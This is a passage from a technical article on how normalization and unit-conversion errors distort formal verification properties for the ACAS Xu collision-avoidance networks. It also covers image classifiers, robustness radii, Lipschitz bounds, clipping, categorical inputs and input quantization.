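| All input bounds left in physical units | distances of 3.37 to 3.66 billion feet | no overlap |
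| Lower distance bound left in feet, upper bound converted | nothing | vacuous proof |
| All input bounds converted twice | distances of 0.60 to 0.68 feet | no overlap |
| Output limit left at 1,500 | scores up to 560,932 | output condition too weak |
| Distance range of 60,760 instead of 60,261 | distances of 55,650.7 to 60,423.5 feet | partial overlap |
| Standard deviation used as the range for ownship speed | speeds of about 2,365 to 2,555 feet per second | no overlap |
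| Angles in radians divided by 360 | intruders within 3.14 degrees of straight ahead | most of R omitted |
| Angles in degrees divided by 2π | angles from −180 to 180 radians | region too large |
| The two speeds swapped | ownship at 100 to 155 feet per second, intruder at 1,140 to 1,200 | no overlap |

If every input bound stays in physical units instead of being normalized, the bounds correspond to an intruder more than twice as far away as the Moon and an ownship flying at over 1.2 million feet per second. The network still returns scores for these inputs, because a ReLU network extrapolates linearly far outside its training data. The verdict depends on the slopes of that extrapolation, so the property could either hold or fail. If someone changes only the lower distance bound from 0.6 to 55,947.691 and leaves the upper bound at 0.68, the input region is empty and any proof is vacuous.

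Converting a threshold twice has the same effect as converting it once for a network file that already includes the normalizer. The region then contains distances of less than a foot, ownship speeds of about half a foot per second and negative intruder speeds. If the error affects only the lower distance bound, "beyond 55,947 feet" becomes "beyond 0.6 feet". A proof over this larger region would still establish the original requirement, but the region would also include near-collisions, where a high clear-of-conflict score is correct.

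Both versions of the ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and five outputs, so a verifier can accept a property written for the wrong one. File names don't reliably show which version a network is. MathWorks uses names such as ACASXU_run2a_1_1_batch_2000 for networks that take feet and radians. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the MATLAB verification toolbox NNV, loads an ONNX file with that name alongside VNN-LIB property files.

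Applying property 1's limit of 1,500 directly to the network's raw output allows scores up to 7.518884 + 373.94992 × 1,500, or about 560,932. This is about 374 times the intended limit, so a proof could allow scores far above 1,500. Conversely, applying the converted limit of 3.9911 to a network that returns scores in their original units would produce counterexamples whose scores are well within the real limit. Neither mistake affects the other nine properties, so correct verdicts on those don't show that property 1's output limit is right.

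A property file can become stale when developers retrain a network on new data, because they often recompute the normalization constants as well. Suppose the mean distance rises to 25,000 feet and the range stays the same. A property file that still contains 0.6 and 0.6798578 would look as plausible as before, but it would now cover distances from about 61,157 to 65,969 feet, all beyond the system's maximum of 60,760.

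Calculating the distance range as the maximum minus the minimum would give 60,760 instead of 60,261 and move both ends of the distance region towards the mean. The verifier would then check about 297 feet too much at the near end and about 336 feet too little at the far end. A proof would therefore not cover the whole intended region, and a counterexample might be spurious because it could lie outside that region.

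Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range causes a larger error. Many machine learning pipelines rescale by the standard deviation, and the formula differs only in its divisor. If ownship speeds are evenly spread over their 1,100-foot-per-second range, their standard deviation is 1,100/√12, or about 318. Thresholds converted with this figure end up about 3.5 times as far from the mean as they should be, at speeds the ownship can't reach.

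Dividing angles in degrees by 2π makes the input region too large, while dividing angles in radians by 360 makes it too small. Property 3 should cover intruders within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, which is 108 feet to either side at a distance of 1,800 feet. Dividing that angle by 360 would leave less than 2 feet to either side. The verifier could then prove the property without checking most of the airspace in front of the aircraft.

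A property can be wrong because its inputs or outputs are in the wrong order. For example, swapping the two speeds in property 1 makes the intruder much faster than the ownship, the opposite of the intended situation. All the values stay within their permitted ranges, so a range check would not reveal the error.

The documentation can make this mistake easy. CAISAR's tutorial *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu* lists the inputs as the two speeds, the distance and the two angles, but the networks take the distance first and the speeds last, as the tutorial explains later. It also lists the outputs as clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right, while in the networks weak right comes before strong left. The list isn't meant as a numbering, but anyone who used it as one for property 9 would check whether weak right, not strong left, had the lowest score.

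The time and the previous advisory, which determine the network file, can also be swapped. MathWorks says the two numbers in each file name are the time index followed by the previous-advisory index, but its own example uses the opposite order. In that example, file 3_2 is for a previous advisory of weak right, the third advisory, and a time of 1 second, the second value in the list of times. NNV also puts the advisory first. Property 10 applies when the previous advisory was strong left and 20 seconds remain, so it uses file 4_5. Someone following MathWorks's description would use file 5_4 instead, which is for a previous advisory of strong right and 10 seconds remaining.

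### Errors on record in ACAS Xu code

Few conversion errors in ACAS Xu code seem to be publicly documented, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. Kaulen and colleagues define a competition instance as a property, a network and a timeout, so an instance doesn't have to identify the normalizer. A file written with a wrong constant runs like any other.

The clearest documented case is in an example file for CAISAR. CAISAR's developers revised the file to let users state all ten properties in physical units. The file's denormalizer already used a mean distance of 19,791.0 instead of 19,791.091. The revision kept this shortened figure and repeated it in the new normalizer.

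With the shortened mean, the lower distance bound in property 1 becomes

(55,947.691 − 19,791.0) / 60,261 ≈ 0.6000015

instead of 0.6. For a network whose deployed normalizer uses the full mean, this bound stands for 55,947.782 feet. The region therefore starts 0.091 feet, or about an inch, too far away. The same shift affects the distance bounds in the other properties.

The practical effect is tiny, because a proof could miss a violation only if the score exceeded 1,500 within that inch and nowhere else in a region more than 4,800 feet wide. MathWorks's proofs of property 1 start at 55,947.691 feet and need no conversion, so they cover the missing inch. The shift is about 25 times the spacing between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near that distance, which is too large to come from rounding in the network's arithmetic.

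The normalizer and denormalizer share the wrong mean, so converting a distance with one and then the other returns the original value, apart from rounding, and a test that does this would not detect the error. The specification as written concerns a network combined with a normalizer that subtracts 19,791.0, so it is not false. A mismatch arises only when someone applies the result to a system that subtracts 19,791.091.

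The older CAISAR tutorial avoids this error by using the converted bounds directly, with 0.6 for the distance, but readers must then reconcile them with the values in the specification. A later revision on Frama-C's code server added a note attributing the difference to a normalization step. In another change, Girard-Satabin, in *[doc] Contextualized warning in ACAS-Xu*, promised built-in normalization functions for a future release. In the revised example file, the functions and their constants are still written out by hand.

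MathWorks' example *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* contains a less obvious discrepancy. The example starts with networks that use physical units and reversed scores, then rescales their weights to match the competition's networks. Its code converts the inputs correctly, but it converts the outputs as if the scores had not been reversed, subtracting the mean of 7.518884 and dividing by 373.94992.

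Reversing the sign of a score also reverses the sign of its mean, so the code would have to add 7.518884 to produce the exact negatives of the competition's outputs. Subtracting it instead makes every output about 0.0402 too low, or 15 points on the original scale. The shift does not change the verdict here because the example uses the code for property 6, which only compares scores.

The shift would matter for property 1, because applying the competition's limit with its sign reversed would require a score of at most about 1,485 instead of 1,500. A proof under this stricter limit would still be sound, but a network with a score of 1,490 would appear to fail. MathWorks did account for the reversed scores in the verifier's settings by changing one option from "max" to "min".

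Copying errors can also occur before any conversion. In its table of the ten properties, MathWorks gives the intruder's speed in property 4 as 0 to 400 feet per second, while Katz and colleagues and CAISAR's example file use 700 to 800. The next row, for property 5, also contains 0 to 400, which suggests that someone copied the figures from there. The two ranges don't overlap, so a proof for one gives no information about the other. The wrong range is hard to spot because both fit the description of an intruder slower than the ownship. The proofs take their bounds from a separate helper function, so the error may affect only the table.

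Some wrong verdicts resemble conversion errors but have another cause. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) tested the ten properties in two forms, one with the bounds converted beforehand and one with the rescaling added to the network. The verifier Marabou's Python interface proved properties 4, 5 and 9 in the converted form but reported counterexamples to them when the network included the rescaling. Another verifier, nnenum, proved all three in both forms using the same constants, so a wrong constant in the specification is an unlikely cause.

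Alberti and colleagues traced the problem to an inconsistency between Marabou and its Python interface and reported it to the developers. The interface also reported a counterexample to property 10 in the converted form, although Marabou itself proved the property. The interface had warned about degraded floating-point accuracy in that case, which may explain the result. Running a reported counterexample through the network helps separate these causes. If the output satisfies the condition in the file, the fault lies in the tool or its arithmetic. If the output violates it, the remaining check is whether the input represents an encounter that the requirement covers.

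## Robustness radii and other distances

The ten ACAS Xu properties set separate limits for each input, so each limit converts with that input's own constants. A robustness property uses one number for all the inputs at once. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label to every input x with

‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ.

The ∞-norm on the left is the largest difference in any single input, so the region is a box around x₀ that extends a distance δ, the radius, in both directions along every input. For ACAS Xu, "the same label" means the same advisory has the lowest score. Researchers call a counterexample an adversarial example, because an attacker could search for a small change that alters the network's decision.

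### One radius, five physical distances

Subtracting two normalized inputs cancels the mean, so a difference Δxᵢ in physical units becomes Δzᵢ = Δxᵢ/σᵢ. A radius δ in normalized space therefore allows input i to change by up to δσᵢ in physical units. The table converts δ = 0.05 to physical units, assuming it applies in normalized space, and to normalized space, assuming it applies in physical units.

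| Input | Range σᵢ | Physical change if δ is normalized | Rescaled change if δ is physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60,261 ft | 3,013 ft | 0.00000083 |
| Angle to the intruder | 2π rad | 18 degrees | 0.0080 |
| Intruder's heading | 2π rad | 18 degrees | 0.0080 |
| Speed of ownship | 1,100 ft/s | 55 ft/s | 0.000045 |
| Speed of intruder | 1,200 ft/s | 60 ft/s | 0.000042 |

If the radius is in physical units, the intruder could move only 0.6 inches closer or farther away, while the angle to it could change by almost 3 degrees. A proof would cover almost no variation in distance or speed.

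Even when the box is defined in normalized space, its physical width depends on the intruder's distance. A change of 18 degrees moves an intruder about 9,400 feet sideways at a distance of 30,000 feet, but only about 470 feet at 1,500 feet. The permitted change in distance is 3,013 feet in both cases. For the closer intruder, the box includes distances from −1,513 to 4,513 feet, so a verifier could return a counterexample at a negative distance. Limiting the normalized distance to values of at least −0.32842, which corresponds to about zero feet, excludes those inputs.

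Angles cause a more serious problem because they wrap around. Suppose the intruder is at 175 degrees, almost directly behind the ownship. The box covers 157 to 193 degrees, but the system reports 193 degrees as −167. The box therefore contains inputs that never occur, those above 180 degrees, and omits real positions between −180 and −167 degrees. Covering those positions requires a second box, with the rescaled angle running from −0.5 to about −0.4639.

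### When the box is a sensible requirement

A box is a natural requirement if it represents measurement error. Suppose the sensors measure distance to within 300 feet, angles to within 2 degrees and speeds to within 10 feet per second. After rescaling, the tolerances are about 0.0050 for distance, 0.0056 for each angle, 0.0091 for the ownship's speed and 0.0083 for the intruder's. These tolerances don't have to be equal, because a property file can give each input its own bounds.

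Some tools accept only one radius. A proof with δ = 0.0091 covers all the tolerances, but it also allows errors of 548 feet and 3.3 degrees, so it may fail only because of errors outside the tolerances. With δ = 0.0049, the box fits inside the tolerances, so any counterexample is a real violation. If the network passes at 0.0049 and fails at 0.0091, the result is inconclusive and the inputs need separate bounds.

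Robustness is also popular because it requires no knowledge of the application. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe it as desirable for every network, since small changes in the input should not cause large jumps in the output. They acknowledge that the right radius varies from point to point. The network should tolerate large changes deep inside the region where one advisory is correct, but a tiny radius may be acceptable near a boundary between two advisories.

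No useful classifier can be robust within the same radius δ around every input. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a finite number of steps of length δ connects any two inputs. If no step could change the label, the network would give every input the same label. This is true in any units, so rescaling the inputs doesn't avoid the problem.

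The radius often comes from the data. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) generated synthetic ACAS Xu data by labelling random inputs with one of the public networks, then used a radius of 0.01 because the classes were about 0.02 apart and robustness at radius ε requires a separation of 2ε. This radius makes the property achievable on the data, but it has no connection to sensor accuracy or to how far apart aircraft should stay. If the radius applies in normalized space, it allows a change of 603 feet in distance alone, or 3.6 degrees in one angle alone.

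*DeepSafe* (2017) derived its regions from clusters of labelled inputs. For one ACAS Xu network, 2,662,704 inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member, and the verifier from the 2017 work searched the 40 densest for adversarial examples. Experts on the system said the examples it found were small-range or border cases and not important. Their judgement is a reason to examine the encounter behind a failed robustness test before calling the failure a defect.

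Clustering is also sensitive to units because it groups inputs by how close together they are. In feet and radians, two intruders flying in opposite directions differ by 3.14 in heading, so a 4-foot difference in distance has a larger effect than opposite headings. After rescaling, the heading difference is 0.5 and the distance difference is 0.00007.

### Which space the published ACAS Xu radii use

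Katz and colleagues (2017) tested robustness at five arbitrary points, using radii (δ) of 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.01. The network was robust at every radius for three of the points. For the other two, the largest safe radius lay between 0.025 and 0.05. They define δ without a unit, although the ten properties are all in physical units.

δ is more likely measured in normalized space than in physical units. In physical units, δ = 0.1 would let the intruder move only 1.2 inches, which hardly tests the distance input. The running times also support the normalized reading. One proof at δ = 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, about four hours. If δ were in physical units, distance and both speeds would have barely varied in that proof, and the two angles would have varied by 0.016 after rescaling. Property 4, which has a narrower range of angles but much wider ranges of distance and speed, took about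 five minutes per network on average. The comparison is rough, because running time also depends on the network and the point.

The follow-up paper provides another clue. It proposes limiting how much each output can change, in place of requiring the same label:

if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ δ, then every output changes by less than ε.

The tests fixed δ at 0.018 and tried ε = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Three of the five points passed at every ε, a fourth passed at 0.02 and 0.03, and the fifth passed only at 0.03. If these limits apply to raw outputs, multiplying by the output range gives about 3.7, 7.5 and 11.2 points of score. A limit of 0.01 points would be strangely strict, since property 1 allows scores up to 1,500.

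If this inference is right, the three points that passed at δ = 0.1 kept the same advisory while the distance changed by up to 6,026 feet, the angles by up to 36 degrees and the speeds by up to 110 or 120 feet per second, which is a strong result for those points. On the physical reading, the same table entries would show almost nothing about robustness to changes in distance.

A single experiment can also mix the two spaces. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, gives one search region as distances from 400 to 10,000 feet with the other inputs fixed. The verifier halved intervals until they were shorter than 0.000001, which produced 2¹⁸ (262,144) pieces. Halving 9,600 feet eighteen times leaves pieces 0.037 feet long, which is well above that limit. But 9,600 feet is 0.1593 in normalized space, and eighteen halvings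 reduce that to 0.0000006, the first length below the limit. The region was therefore in feet and the precision in normalized units, where 0.000001 is about 0.06 feet. ReluVal found adversarial inputs only beyond 6,402.36 feet, a boundary given to 0.01 feet, which is finer than that precision.

Stating a perturbation as a share of each input's span avoids the ambiguity. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) bounds the probability that a random perturbation changes the network's behaviour. Its ACAS Xu test varies each of the first two inputs by at most 5% of its span. The distance can change by up to 3,038 feet (0.0504 after rescaling) and the angle by up to 18 degrees (exactly 0.05 after rescaling).

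These figures nearly match δ = 0.05 only because ACAS Xu divides each input by a constant close to its full span. If a network divided by the standard deviation instead, and ownship speeds were evenly spread, a radius of 0.05 would allow a change of 16 feet per second, about 1.4% of the span. Five percent of the span would still be 55 feet per second.

### Pixel radii and image normalization

Image classifiers have the same problem, with less obvious units. A pixel's intensity is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, or that number divided by 255. A radius of 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1 lets every colour value change by up to eight intensity levels. Many networks then subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation s for each colour channel, so a pixel radius ε becomes ε/s in the normalized input.

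The table uses the constants common among networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Channel | Mean | Standard deviation | 8/255 after rescaling | Valid range after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | 0.1370 | −2.118 to 2.249 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.1401 | −2.036 to 2.429 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | 0.1394 | −1.804 to 2.640 |

No single normalized radius is exactly right for all three channels. Using 0.1401 for all of them covers the intended region but also allows perturbations of slightly more than eight levels in red and blue.

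Forgetting to divide the radius by s has a much larger effect. If s is 0.25, a radius of 8/255 applied to the rescaled image allows a change of only 8/255 × 0.25 = 2/255 in the original pixels. The proof is valid for that smaller box, but a paper that reported it as robustness at 8/255 would overstate the radius fourfold. If the network file already includes the normalizer, dividing the radius by s allows a change of 32/255 in the original pixels and makes the network look far less robust than it is.

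ReluVal's results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, show how sensitive such scores can be to the radius. Out of 1,000 test images, the verifier proved 956 safe at a radius of 1 but only 721 at a radius of 2. The unit must be intensity levels. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 would include every possible image, and a network that is 98.28% accurate on ten digits could not give all of them the same label. Since doubling the radius reduced the number of images proved safe by 235, a fourfold error in the radius could easily reverse the ranking of two methods.

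The verification competition guards against part of this. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) defines image robustness with an ∞-norm radius ε around the original image x. The tools receive the same network and the same explicit bounds for every input, so they all solve the same problem whatever convention the benchmark's creator used. Comparisons between separate papers lack this protection. From 2022 onwards, creators also had to supply randomized instances, usually by script, and a wrong conversion in the script would affect every new instance.

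Scripts that build these boxes often clip them to the valid pixel range of 0 to 1. The clipping has to happen before rescaling or use the rescaled limits in the last column of the table. For example, a red value of 0.2 rescales to −1.2445, with a box from about −1.382 to −1.108. Intersecting that box with the range 0 to 1 leaves nothing, so any proof is vacuous. Code that instead forces each bound into that range sets both to 0, which fixes the pixel at the mean red value of 0.485, so the verifier checks a different image.

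Dividing by a fixed s is the simple case. Some pipelines instead compute the mean and standard deviation from each image, so changing a pixel also changes the normalization, and no fixed factor converts the radius.

### Lipschitz bounds and changes of norm

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast an output can change. If one raw output g has the bound L, then for any two normalized inputs z and z′,

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖.

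The restored score is G(x) = m + r·g(z), where z is the rescaled x. For two physical inputs that differ by Δx, substituting gives

|G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ rL‖Δx/σ‖,

where Δx/σ divides each difference by its own range. With one input, or the same σ for every input, the bound in physical units is simply rL/σ.

When the input ranges differ, the usual way to get back to an ordinary norm is to replace every σᵢ with the smallest one, since ‖Δx/σ‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖/σ_min. The resulting physical bound, rL/σ_min, is valid but very loose for ACAS Xu, where the smallest range is the 2π of the angles. If L = 1, the bound is 373.95/6.283, or about 59.5 points per unit (a foot, a radian or a foot per second). Under this bound, a 100-foot change in distance could alter the score by up to 5,952 points. Dividing by the range for distance, 60,261, gives a limit of 0.62 points.

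Converting in the other direction uses the largest range and loses precision again. A physical bound K becomes Kσ_max/r in normalized space, so a round trip multiplies the original L by σ_max/σ_min, which is about 9,591 for ACAS Xu. Keeping the weighted norm ‖Δx/σ‖ avoids the loss completely. So does a separate bound Kᵢ for each input, which converts exactly to rKᵢ/σᵢ and gives

|G(x) − G(x′)| ≤ r Σ (Kᵢ/σᵢ)|Δxᵢ|.

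The same ratio determines how much rescaling distorts a ball, the set of all inputs within a given radius. Rescaling turns a ball in the 2-norm (straight-line distance) into an ellipsoid, and a ball in the ∞-norm into a box with unequal sides. In normalized space, a physical ball of radius ρ contains the ball of radius ρ/σ_max and fits inside the ball of radius ρ/σ_min. These two radii differ by about 2% for the ImageNet constants, so one radius is a reasonable summary, but they differ by a factor of 9,591 for ACAS Xu.

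Lipschitz bounds can also certify robustness. If the winning output leads every other output by at least M, and the difference between any two outputs has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the label cannot change within a distance of M/L. With a lead of 0.2 and L = 2, the certified radius is 0.1 in normalized space. If every channel has s = 0.25, that is 0.025 in pixel space, or about 6.4/255. Folding the normalizer into the network's first layer gives the pixel radius directly, because dividing the inputs by 0.25 multiplies L by four.

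Changing the norm requires a separate conversion. *Formal Security Analysis* observes that a proof for an ∞-norm radius also covers the 2-norm ball of the same radius, because no single input can differ by more than the 2-norm distance. This holds only if both radii are in the same space. In the other direction, the corners of an ∞-norm box of radius ρ over n inputs are at a 2-norm distance of ρ√n from its center, so a 2-norm certificate of radius R covers only a box of radius R/√n. For an MNIST image, n = 784 and √n = 28. With s = 0.25, a normalized 2-norm radius of 1 becomes 0.25 in pixel units, which guarantees an ∞-norm radius of only 0.25/28, or about 2.3/255.

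## Preprocessing that is not a fixed linear rescaling

Converting the corners of a box works for a fixed linear rescaling because it keeps values in order and leaves no gaps between the converted bounds. Some preprocessing steps don't keep values in order, so the most extreme result can come from the middle of the region. Squaring, for example, turns both −1 and 1 into 1 but leaves 0 at 0, so a region built from the converted ends of the interval from −1 to 1 would contain almost none of the squared values. Some steps leave gaps, so a box contains numbers that no physical input produces, and a counterexample may not correspond to any physical input.

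There are three ways to get a sound result anyway. An exact encoding adds the preprocessing step to the network or the property, so the verifier searches over the original inputs. An over-approximation uses a region that contains every converted input and possibly other points. Proofs over this region are sound, but counterexamples need checking. A restricted region limits the requirement to inputs on which the step is easy to convert, and leaves it unproved for all other inputs.

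### Clipping

The ACAS Xu network files store a minimum and a maximum for each input, which software can use to clip values to the range seen in training. Clipping replaces any value above the maximum with the maximum and any value below the minimum with the minimum, so a distance of 62,000 feet becomes 60,760 feet before rescaling.

Property 6 allows distances up to 62,000, while properties 7, 8 and 10 stop at 60,760. The usual formula converts 62,000 to 0.7004, but a system that clips distances at 60,760 never sends the network a normalized distance above 0.6799.

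A proof of property 6 up to 0.7004 is still sound for such a system, because the region contains every value the network can receive. A counterexample at 0.69 might not be a real violation, because 0.69 corresponds to 61,371 feet, and at that distance the clipped system would send the network 0.6799, which might lead to a different advisory. Running the whole pipeline at 61,371 feet would show whether the violation is real.

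Clipping can invalidate a proof if the region lies entirely beyond the maximum. Suppose a requirement covers distances from 61,000 to 62,000 feet. The usual formula gives the region 0.6838 to 0.7004, but the network receives 0.6799 at all of those distances, so the proof covers no input the network can receive. Intersecting the region with the valid range leaves nothing, which makes the proof vacuous. Clipping both bounds before rescaling them gives the correct region, the single point 0.6799. This works for any box because clipping never reverses the order of two values and leaves no gaps.

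A constraint that links several inputs cannot simply be applied to their clipped values. For example, a property might cover encounters in which the ownship is at least 100 feet per second faster than the intruder. Speeds of 1,280 and 1,150 satisfy this condition, but clipping reduces the first to 1,200 and the difference to 50. A property file that applied the same condition to the clipped speeds would omit this encounter.

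An exact encoding handles both kinds of constraint. To compare several scores, MathWorks uses the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). The same idea expresses clipping between a minimum l and a maximum h with two ReLU nodes:

clip(x) = h − ReLU(h − l − ReLU(x − l)).

For a distance of 62,000 feet, this gives 60,760 − ReLU(−1,240) = 60,760. Clipping all five inputs would add ten nodes to the 300 already in each network. If the added layers also do the rescaling, the verifier can take the region in feet, radians and feet per second and return counterexamples in the same units.

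Some ACAS Xu pipelines do not clip their inputs. In one encounter from a MathWorks example, the aircraft start 87,472 feet apart, and the code passes that distance straight to the network. The distance normalizes to 1.123, far outside the training range. A third design ignores the network beyond 60,760 feet and always issues clear of conflict there. Property 6 requires clear of conflict, so a proof that the network satisfies it up to 62,000 feet holds for all three designs. The third design would fail a requirement to turn at 61,000 feet, whatever the network's output.

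### Categories

Letting a yes/no input take any value from 0 to 1 is an over-approximation, so a counterexample at 0.97 does not establish a real violation unless the property also fails at 0 or 1 with the other inputs unchanged. If it holds at both, it could still fail for other values of those inputs, so the next step is to run two queries, one with the yes/no input fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1.

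ACAS Xu avoids this problem by having a separate network for each combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation, so no query mixes two categories and each query is exact. But time is continuous, so some rule has to assign a time such as 75 seconds to one of the nine available values. A claim about behavior at 75 seconds has to use the same rule as the aircraft.

A single network could instead take the previous advisory as a sixth input, numbered from 0 to 4. A counterexample at 1.5 would be halfway between weak left and weak right. The more common coding uses one input per category and sets one to 1 and the others to 0. If each input can range from 0 to 1, the region includes an encounter with all five previous advisories at once and another with none. Requiring the five inputs to sum to 1 removes both but still allows a mixture of half weak left and half strong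 right.

One extra ReLU node can restrict a yes/no input to its real values. Let

t = x − ReLU(2x − 1).

For x between 0 and 1, t is zero at both ends and positive in between, with a maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5. Adding t as a network output and requiring t ≤ 0 in the counterexample search therefore restricts x to 0 or 1. A verifier that tolerates small errors may still accept a value very close to 0 or 1.

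Even with this encoding, the verifier may have to consider a large share of the input combinations, and twenty yes/no inputs have 1,048,576 of them. Katz and colleagues' proof that verification is NP-complete gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It turns a standard hard problem about true/false variables into a property of a network whose inputs are 0 or 1, so an efficient method for verifying all such networks would also solve that problem efficiently.

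Rescaling can also change the numbers that represent a category. Suppose "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, and 30% of the training examples are "yes". If the pipeline subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, "no" becomes −0.655 and "yes" becomes 1.528. A property file that fixes the network's input at 0 and then at 1 would test neither answer, even though its proofs would appear to cover both exactly.

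### Constants computed from each image

Some image pipelines calculate the mean m and standard deviation s separately for every image, so the normalized value of pixel i is

zᵢ = (xᵢ − m(x)) / s(x).

Changing one pixel changes m and s, and therefore every normalized value. For example, a three-pixel image might have two pixels fixed at 0.25 and 0.75 and a third that can vary from 0.15 to 0.35. The table shows how the normalized value of the pixel fixed at 0.75 changes.

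| Third pixel | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalized value of the pixel at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.383 | 0.262 | 1.397 |
| 0.25 | 0.417 | 0.236 | 1.414 |
| 0.35 | 0.450 | 0.216 | 1.389 |

The two ends give 1.397 and 1.389, but the largest value, 1.414, occurs in the middle, so a region built from the corners would omit it. Using the original image's normalization constants for the whole region is also wrong. If the third pixel starts at 0.25, that method keeps the fixed pixel at 1.414, although the deployed network receives a lower value whenever the third pixel changes.

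A sound over-approximation needs bounds on the mean and standard deviation. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the mean changes by at most ε. The standard deviation also changes by at most ε, because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the two standard deviations. The difference between a pixel and the mean therefore changes by at most 2ε. For a pixel that starts a distance d above the mean, with d at least 2ε and the original standard deviation s₀ greater than ε,

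(d − 2ε)/(s₀ + ε) ≤ zᵢ ≤ (d + 2ε)/(s₀ − ε).

With d = s₀ = 0.25 and ε = 8/255, the normalized value lies between 0.666 and 1.430. Fixed constants would give 0.875 to 1.125, an interval about a third as wide. The wider interval makes a proof harder, and the bound becomes useless for low-contrast images, where s₀ − ε approaches zero.

Most of the wider region is also unreachable. The normalized values of an image always add up to zero, and their squares add up to the number of pixels, so every network input for a 28-by-28 image lies exactly 28 units from the origin. A counterexample that fails either condition corresponds to no image. If it meets both, it corresponds to many images, because making an image uniformly brighter or increasing its contrast leaves the normalized values unchanged. The violation is real only if at least one of those images lies within the original pixel bounds.

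An exact encoding has to calculate m and s. Subtracting the mean is linear and fits into an ordinary layer, but dividing by the standard deviation requires squares, a square root and a division. A finite network of weighted sums and ReLU nodes can only approximate these operations, so the verifier has to support them. Restricting the requirement to changes in brightness and contrast gives an exact result without verification, because the network's input doesn't change, but the result doesn't cover other perturbations. Replacing the per-image constants with fixed ones makes the conversion linear again, but it changes the deployed system and usually means retraining the network.

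### Resizing and text

Image resizing is often linear but changes the number of pixels. Suppose a pipeline shrinks a photograph by replacing each block of four pixels with its average. If every original pixel can change by ε, every average can also change by ε, and the averages vary independently because the blocks share no pixels, so converting the corners still gives the exact region. A counterexample in the small image is real if at least one of the photographs that shrink to it lies in the intended region. Shifting all four pixels in each block of the original photograph by the same amount usually produces one.

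Enlarging an image causes more trouble because the resulting pixels aren't independent. If the pipeline copies each pixel of a 28-by-28 image into a 2-by-2 block, the network has 3,136 inputs but only 784 independent values. A box around the enlarged image lets the four copies of a pixel differ, which never happens in deployment. A proof over that box is sound, but most points in the box don't correspond to any original image. Adding the resizing step to the network as a linear first layer is exact and reduces the search to the 784 original values.

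Neither method accounts for the fact that image files usually store whole intensity levels. A pixel that may change by up to eight levels has at most 17 possible values, but the verifier searches the whole continuous range. Rounding a counterexample to whole levels and running the pipeline again shows whether the violation persists. If it disappears, the property is still undecided, because another combination of whole levels could violate it.

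Text has much larger gaps between valid inputs. Language networks typically use a table to replace each word, or part of a word, with a list of numbers called an embedding. With 50,000 words and 300 numbers per word, the valid inputs for one position in a sentence are 50,000 isolated points in a 300-dimensional space. A small box around one word's embedding may contain no other word's embedding. A proof for that box then covers only one real input, the original sentence, which could have been checked by running the network once.

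Cordeiro and colleagues describe a similar difficulty for data in general. They see no reason to specify how a network should behave on inputs it will never encounter, but usually nobody can define exactly which inputs it will encounter. The usual alternative is a small region around each training example. For text, a list of permitted substitutions can define a more meaningful region.

If a requirement allows ten synonyms for each of five words, there are 11⁵, or 161,051, possible sentences, and running the network on all of them gives an exact answer. With twenty such words there are more than 10²⁰, too many to run. An over-approximation could use, at each position, the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. A tighter one would allow only weighted averages of those embeddings, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Both regions contain every permitted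 sentence, so a proof covers them all, but they also contain points between words, so a counterexample may not correspond to a permitted sentence.

### Rounding inputs to a grid

Rounding, or quantization, is a nonlinear step that replaces a continuous input with one of a limited number of values. If the number of possible inputs is small enough, verification doesn't require converting a region or analysing the network's internal calculations. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposes adding rounding to the deployed system for this reason.

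Their method places a function q before the network, so the system computes f(q(x)) instead of f(x). For an evenly spaced grid with step s and offset b,

q(x) = s × round((x − b)/s) + b.

For an uneven grid, q picks the nearest value. To check a property with the input condition P, the method collects the set of grid points that inputs satisfying P can round to,

S_P = {q(x) : P(x)},

and runs the network on each one. P can stay in physical units, and the normalizer is just another part of the code that runs, so there is no threshold to convert.

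Jia and Rinard trained two networks of their own. The developers of ACAS Xu had told them that regulations prevented the release of the original training data, so they adapted HorizontalCAS, an open-source version of the system. Their grid has 32 distances, 41 angles, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, for a total of 860,672 combinations. They tested property 9, which requires a strong left turn when an intruder is nearby, even after a weak right advisory.

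| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 50 nodes | 7 layers of 100 nodes |
| Same advisory as the lookup table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| Verifying the unrounded network with ReluVal | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| Running the 60 grid points for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| Running the whole grid | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

ReluVal took 275 times as long on one network as on the other, while running the whole grid took only a little over twice as long. One pass over the grid can also check any number of properties, with extra time needed only to test their conditions. Adding the quantizer slowed the network by about 2%.

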